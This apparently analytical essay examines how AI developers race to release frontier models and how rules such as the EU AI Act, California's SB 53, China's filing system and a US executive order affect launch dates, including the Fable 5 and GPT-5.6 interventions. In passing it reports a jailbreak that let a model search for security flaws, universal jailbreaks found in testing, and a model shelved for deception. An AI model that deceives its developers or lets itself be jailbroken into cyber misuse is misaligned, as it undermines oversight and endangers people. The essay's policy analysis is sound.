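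Qi's model leaves out one benefit of a wait with a well-defined start. If the law forbids a launch before a certain date, the developer loses no sales by testing until then and has little reason to stop early. Rivals would also learn from a public declaration that a launch was coming, which makes it safer for them to hold back a finished model of their own.

However, a fixed wait delays a careful developer's minor update as long as a careless developer's new flagship model. Testers also need different amounts of time for different dangers, so no single waiting period suits them all.

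### Making first place worth less

Rules can also reduce the reward for being first. In Qi's example, cutting the first mover's share from 70% to 55% delays the first release by more than the tax does. But a rule would have to remove nearly all the advantage to move the release close to the date a lone firm would choose.

Choi and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to what a developer learns from its users and to AI agents that learn a person's habits and preferences. Someone who switches has to start again with an agent that has learned none of them. Data portability, the right to take one's data to another supplier, would make switching easier. European law already gives people a right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company, in a form that other software can read. But it doesn't give businesses an easy way to move all the instructions and connections they have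 built around one model.

Easier switching weakens the reason to launch a day before a rival, but it may also give developers more reason to launch soon after finishing a model. Customers who can leave at any time move sooner to the newest good model, so each model earns its money over a shorter period. On OpenRouter, a week's delay already costs roughly 3% to 5% of a model's lifetime revenue. If models lost customers twice as fast, a week's delay could cost about twice that share.

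Choi and colleagues also suggest limiting how similar the firms' technologies are, because similar risks make a rush more likely. They acknowledge that governments have few ways to change either this similarity or the first-mover advantage. They conclude that direct regulation based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

### The rules in force

Existing rules mostly require developers to examine their models and publish something about the results. Few specify how safe a model has to be or how long testing has to last.

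| Rule | What it sets | Whom it binds | Effect on release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties to test models and reduce risks, without a common pass mark | Developers that offer large general-purpose models in the EU | Hard to detect |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure by release day | Large frontier developers | Small |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly disclosure and incident reports | Large frontier developers | None in 2026 |
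| China's filing system | Approval before release, mostly based on content | Services open to the public in China | Delays of months for the first chatbots |
| US framework | Up to 30 days of government access | Nobody, officially | Uncertain |

The EU AI Act comes closest to a minimum standard. Developers whose models used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations in training must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce any serious risks to society and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand changes or have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum is $600 million, which could easily exceed what it would gain from launching a few weeks early.

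But the law doesn't set a result that a model has to achieve. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which each developer defines the level of risk it considers acceptable and goes ahead only if its model stays within that level. Two developers can follow the same code and stop testing at different points. The code makes it harder for a developer to release a model that fails its own criteria, but a developer under pressure could write looser criteria. Meta refused to sign the code, although the law still applies to the company.

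The Act also covers only what companies offer in Europe. As Qi points out, a developer can release a model earlier elsewhere. If most customers are outside Europe, developers will still compete to release first there, and Europeans will just get the model later. The delay may not make them safer, since a criminal in another country can use the model against them.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on frontier developers. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law based on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish the safety framework they follow. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law also requires them to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally,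 which most other rules don't cover.

A developer could satisfy SB 53 with three days of testing if it reported this honestly. The law makes the company bear slightly more of the harm, because customers, journalists and courts can use a published report as evidence against it. The fine is at most $1 million per violation. A developer whose model will earn $1 billion loses $30 million to $50million by launching a week later, at the rates on OpenRouter, so the fine alone wouldn't make it delay a launch by even a day to complete the required paperwork.

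SpaceXAI released its model Grok 4.5 in the summer of 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, the watchdog group The Midas Project argued that the company may have broken the law by not publishing the required reports with the model. If that is right, rivals that publish on time are following a rule that doesn't bind everyone in practice.

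New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, the RAISE Act. It would have set a standard, though a vague one, by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in 2027, so it can't explain any launch date in 2026.

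The Center for AI Safety reports that the governor of Illinois signed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of AI developers. An audit may reveal that a company routinely cuts its tests short, but it would come too late to delay any particular launch.

All of these state laws could be temporary. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for a federal law that would override state AI rules (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A developer has less reason to adopt a slower testing process to comply with a law that may soon be overridden.

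### China's filing system

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a generative AI service to the public. This requirement is closer to a minimum standard than to a fixed waiting period, because a company can launch once officials approve its service, however long that takes. Qi, however, treats it as a mandatory waiting period.

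Guidance for the assessment sets an unusually concrete standard. It calls for a test bank of questions that a model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. But much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, so a model could pass and still be good at breaking into computer networks.

The system did change launch dates. The search company Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and let invited users try it, but did not open it to everyone until August 31, after the authorities had approved it. Several competitors opened their own chatbots to the public on the same day. Each had a reason to launch first, but none could. This is the expected result of a rule that binds all rivals at once, although here the date depended on the officials' schedule rather than the quality of the chatbots.

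Qi predicts that models released under such a system will be worse than comparable ones elsewhere, because companies will submit them too early. With the correction, this prediction no longer follows from the theory. Comparing Chinese and American models would be a poor test of it anyway, because Chinese developers also have less access to advanced chips. The rules don't cover services offered only abroad, so a Chinese developer can still race for foreign customers.

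### Thirty days for the US government

In June 2026 the United States created something like a waiting period. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409, requires agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order explicitly rules out using its section on the framework to create a mandatory license.

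Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the model's release to partners, who may then have it to themselves for a while. The public could therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, instead describes the 30 days as a review before public release.

The order sets a maximum period for government access but no minimum, so a developer could give the government access for two days before release and still comply. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives objected that this would slow releases. The maximum is in effect a deadline for the reviewers. The FDA's experience gives some reason for concern about such deadlines, though the evidence that the FDA's deadlines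 led to unsafe approvals is weak.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order creates a framework for workable regulation but fails to make it mandatory. That is a serious weakness when the concern is rivals releasing first, because a developer that volunteers for a 30-day review gives a month's head start to any rival that doesn't.

The administration finished the framework in August and showed it to the large AI companies without publishing it. The Center for AI Safety reports that the review covers only cybersecurity. If so, it was not designed to catch the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Models with downloadable weights were at first exempt, although the White House was reportedly planning to include them once they reached the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best of them were four to seven months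 behind closed models in cyber ability. An exemption makes little difference to a race decided in days, but it limits how long developers can keep a dangerous ability from the public by delaying a closed model.

### Two interrupted launches

The U.S. government had already shown that it could stop a release. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the government barred all foreign nationals from using it or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

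According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government reportedly imposed the restrictions because Amazon had discovered a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for security flaws. Anthropic worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, 19 days after withdrawing the models (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

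Anthropic disputed the decision in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the launch. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. It still supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

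A forced withdrawal works somewhat like liability, because the developer bears some of the cost of a faulty release. At 3% to 5% of lifetime revenue per week, a 19-day withdrawal would cost 8% to 14%, minus whatever customers spent on Anthropic's older models instead. Liability encourages testing when a company can tell which faults will be expensive, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern. A penalty that seems arbitrary mostly encourages a company to stay on good terms with officials.

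OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* puts the number of partners at 20, and The Next Web (2026) cites a report that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. It released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days later than planned.

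Some of the repairs before that date were important. The UK institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden cyber abilities, within hours of testing. OpenAI says it fixed them before the public release. The published accounts don't show how many repairs OpenAI made in the extra 13 days, or whether it would have made them anyway. Still, the wait was useful because the model was not frozen. The request also came too late for OpenAI to submit an earlier version instead. Once developers expect a review every time, they can plan for it, and some of the extra testing time may disappear.

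The two interventions happened to affect the closest rivals within two weeks of each other. If Anthropic alone had been held back, OpenAI would have launched while Fable 5 was unavailable. In theory, a developer whose main rival is off the market can test for longer with less risk of losing ground. OpenAI still planned an open launch, though it may have chosen the date before Anthropic's withdrawal.

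### A rule that nobody can read

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers can no longer treat the government's requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, reached the same conclusion in June. If they are right, the framework may constrain the leading American developers more than its text suggests, and could remove much of the gain from launching first, since no company could release a strong model without the government's consent.

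But government consent can also create an advantage. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. If so, the company with the best connections would get a few weeks alone on the market, and developers would compete for officials' favor as well as for customers.

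Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would give oversight to a civilian agency whose decisions people could see and question. As of October, the existing framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. It is easy to justify keeping the details of a cyber test secret, since publishing them would help developers train for it and criminals learn from it. But keeping secret who has to wait, and for how long, defeats much of the purpose. A developer can safely spend another three weeks on testing if it knows that its rivals must do the same, which it can't learn from an unpublished rule.
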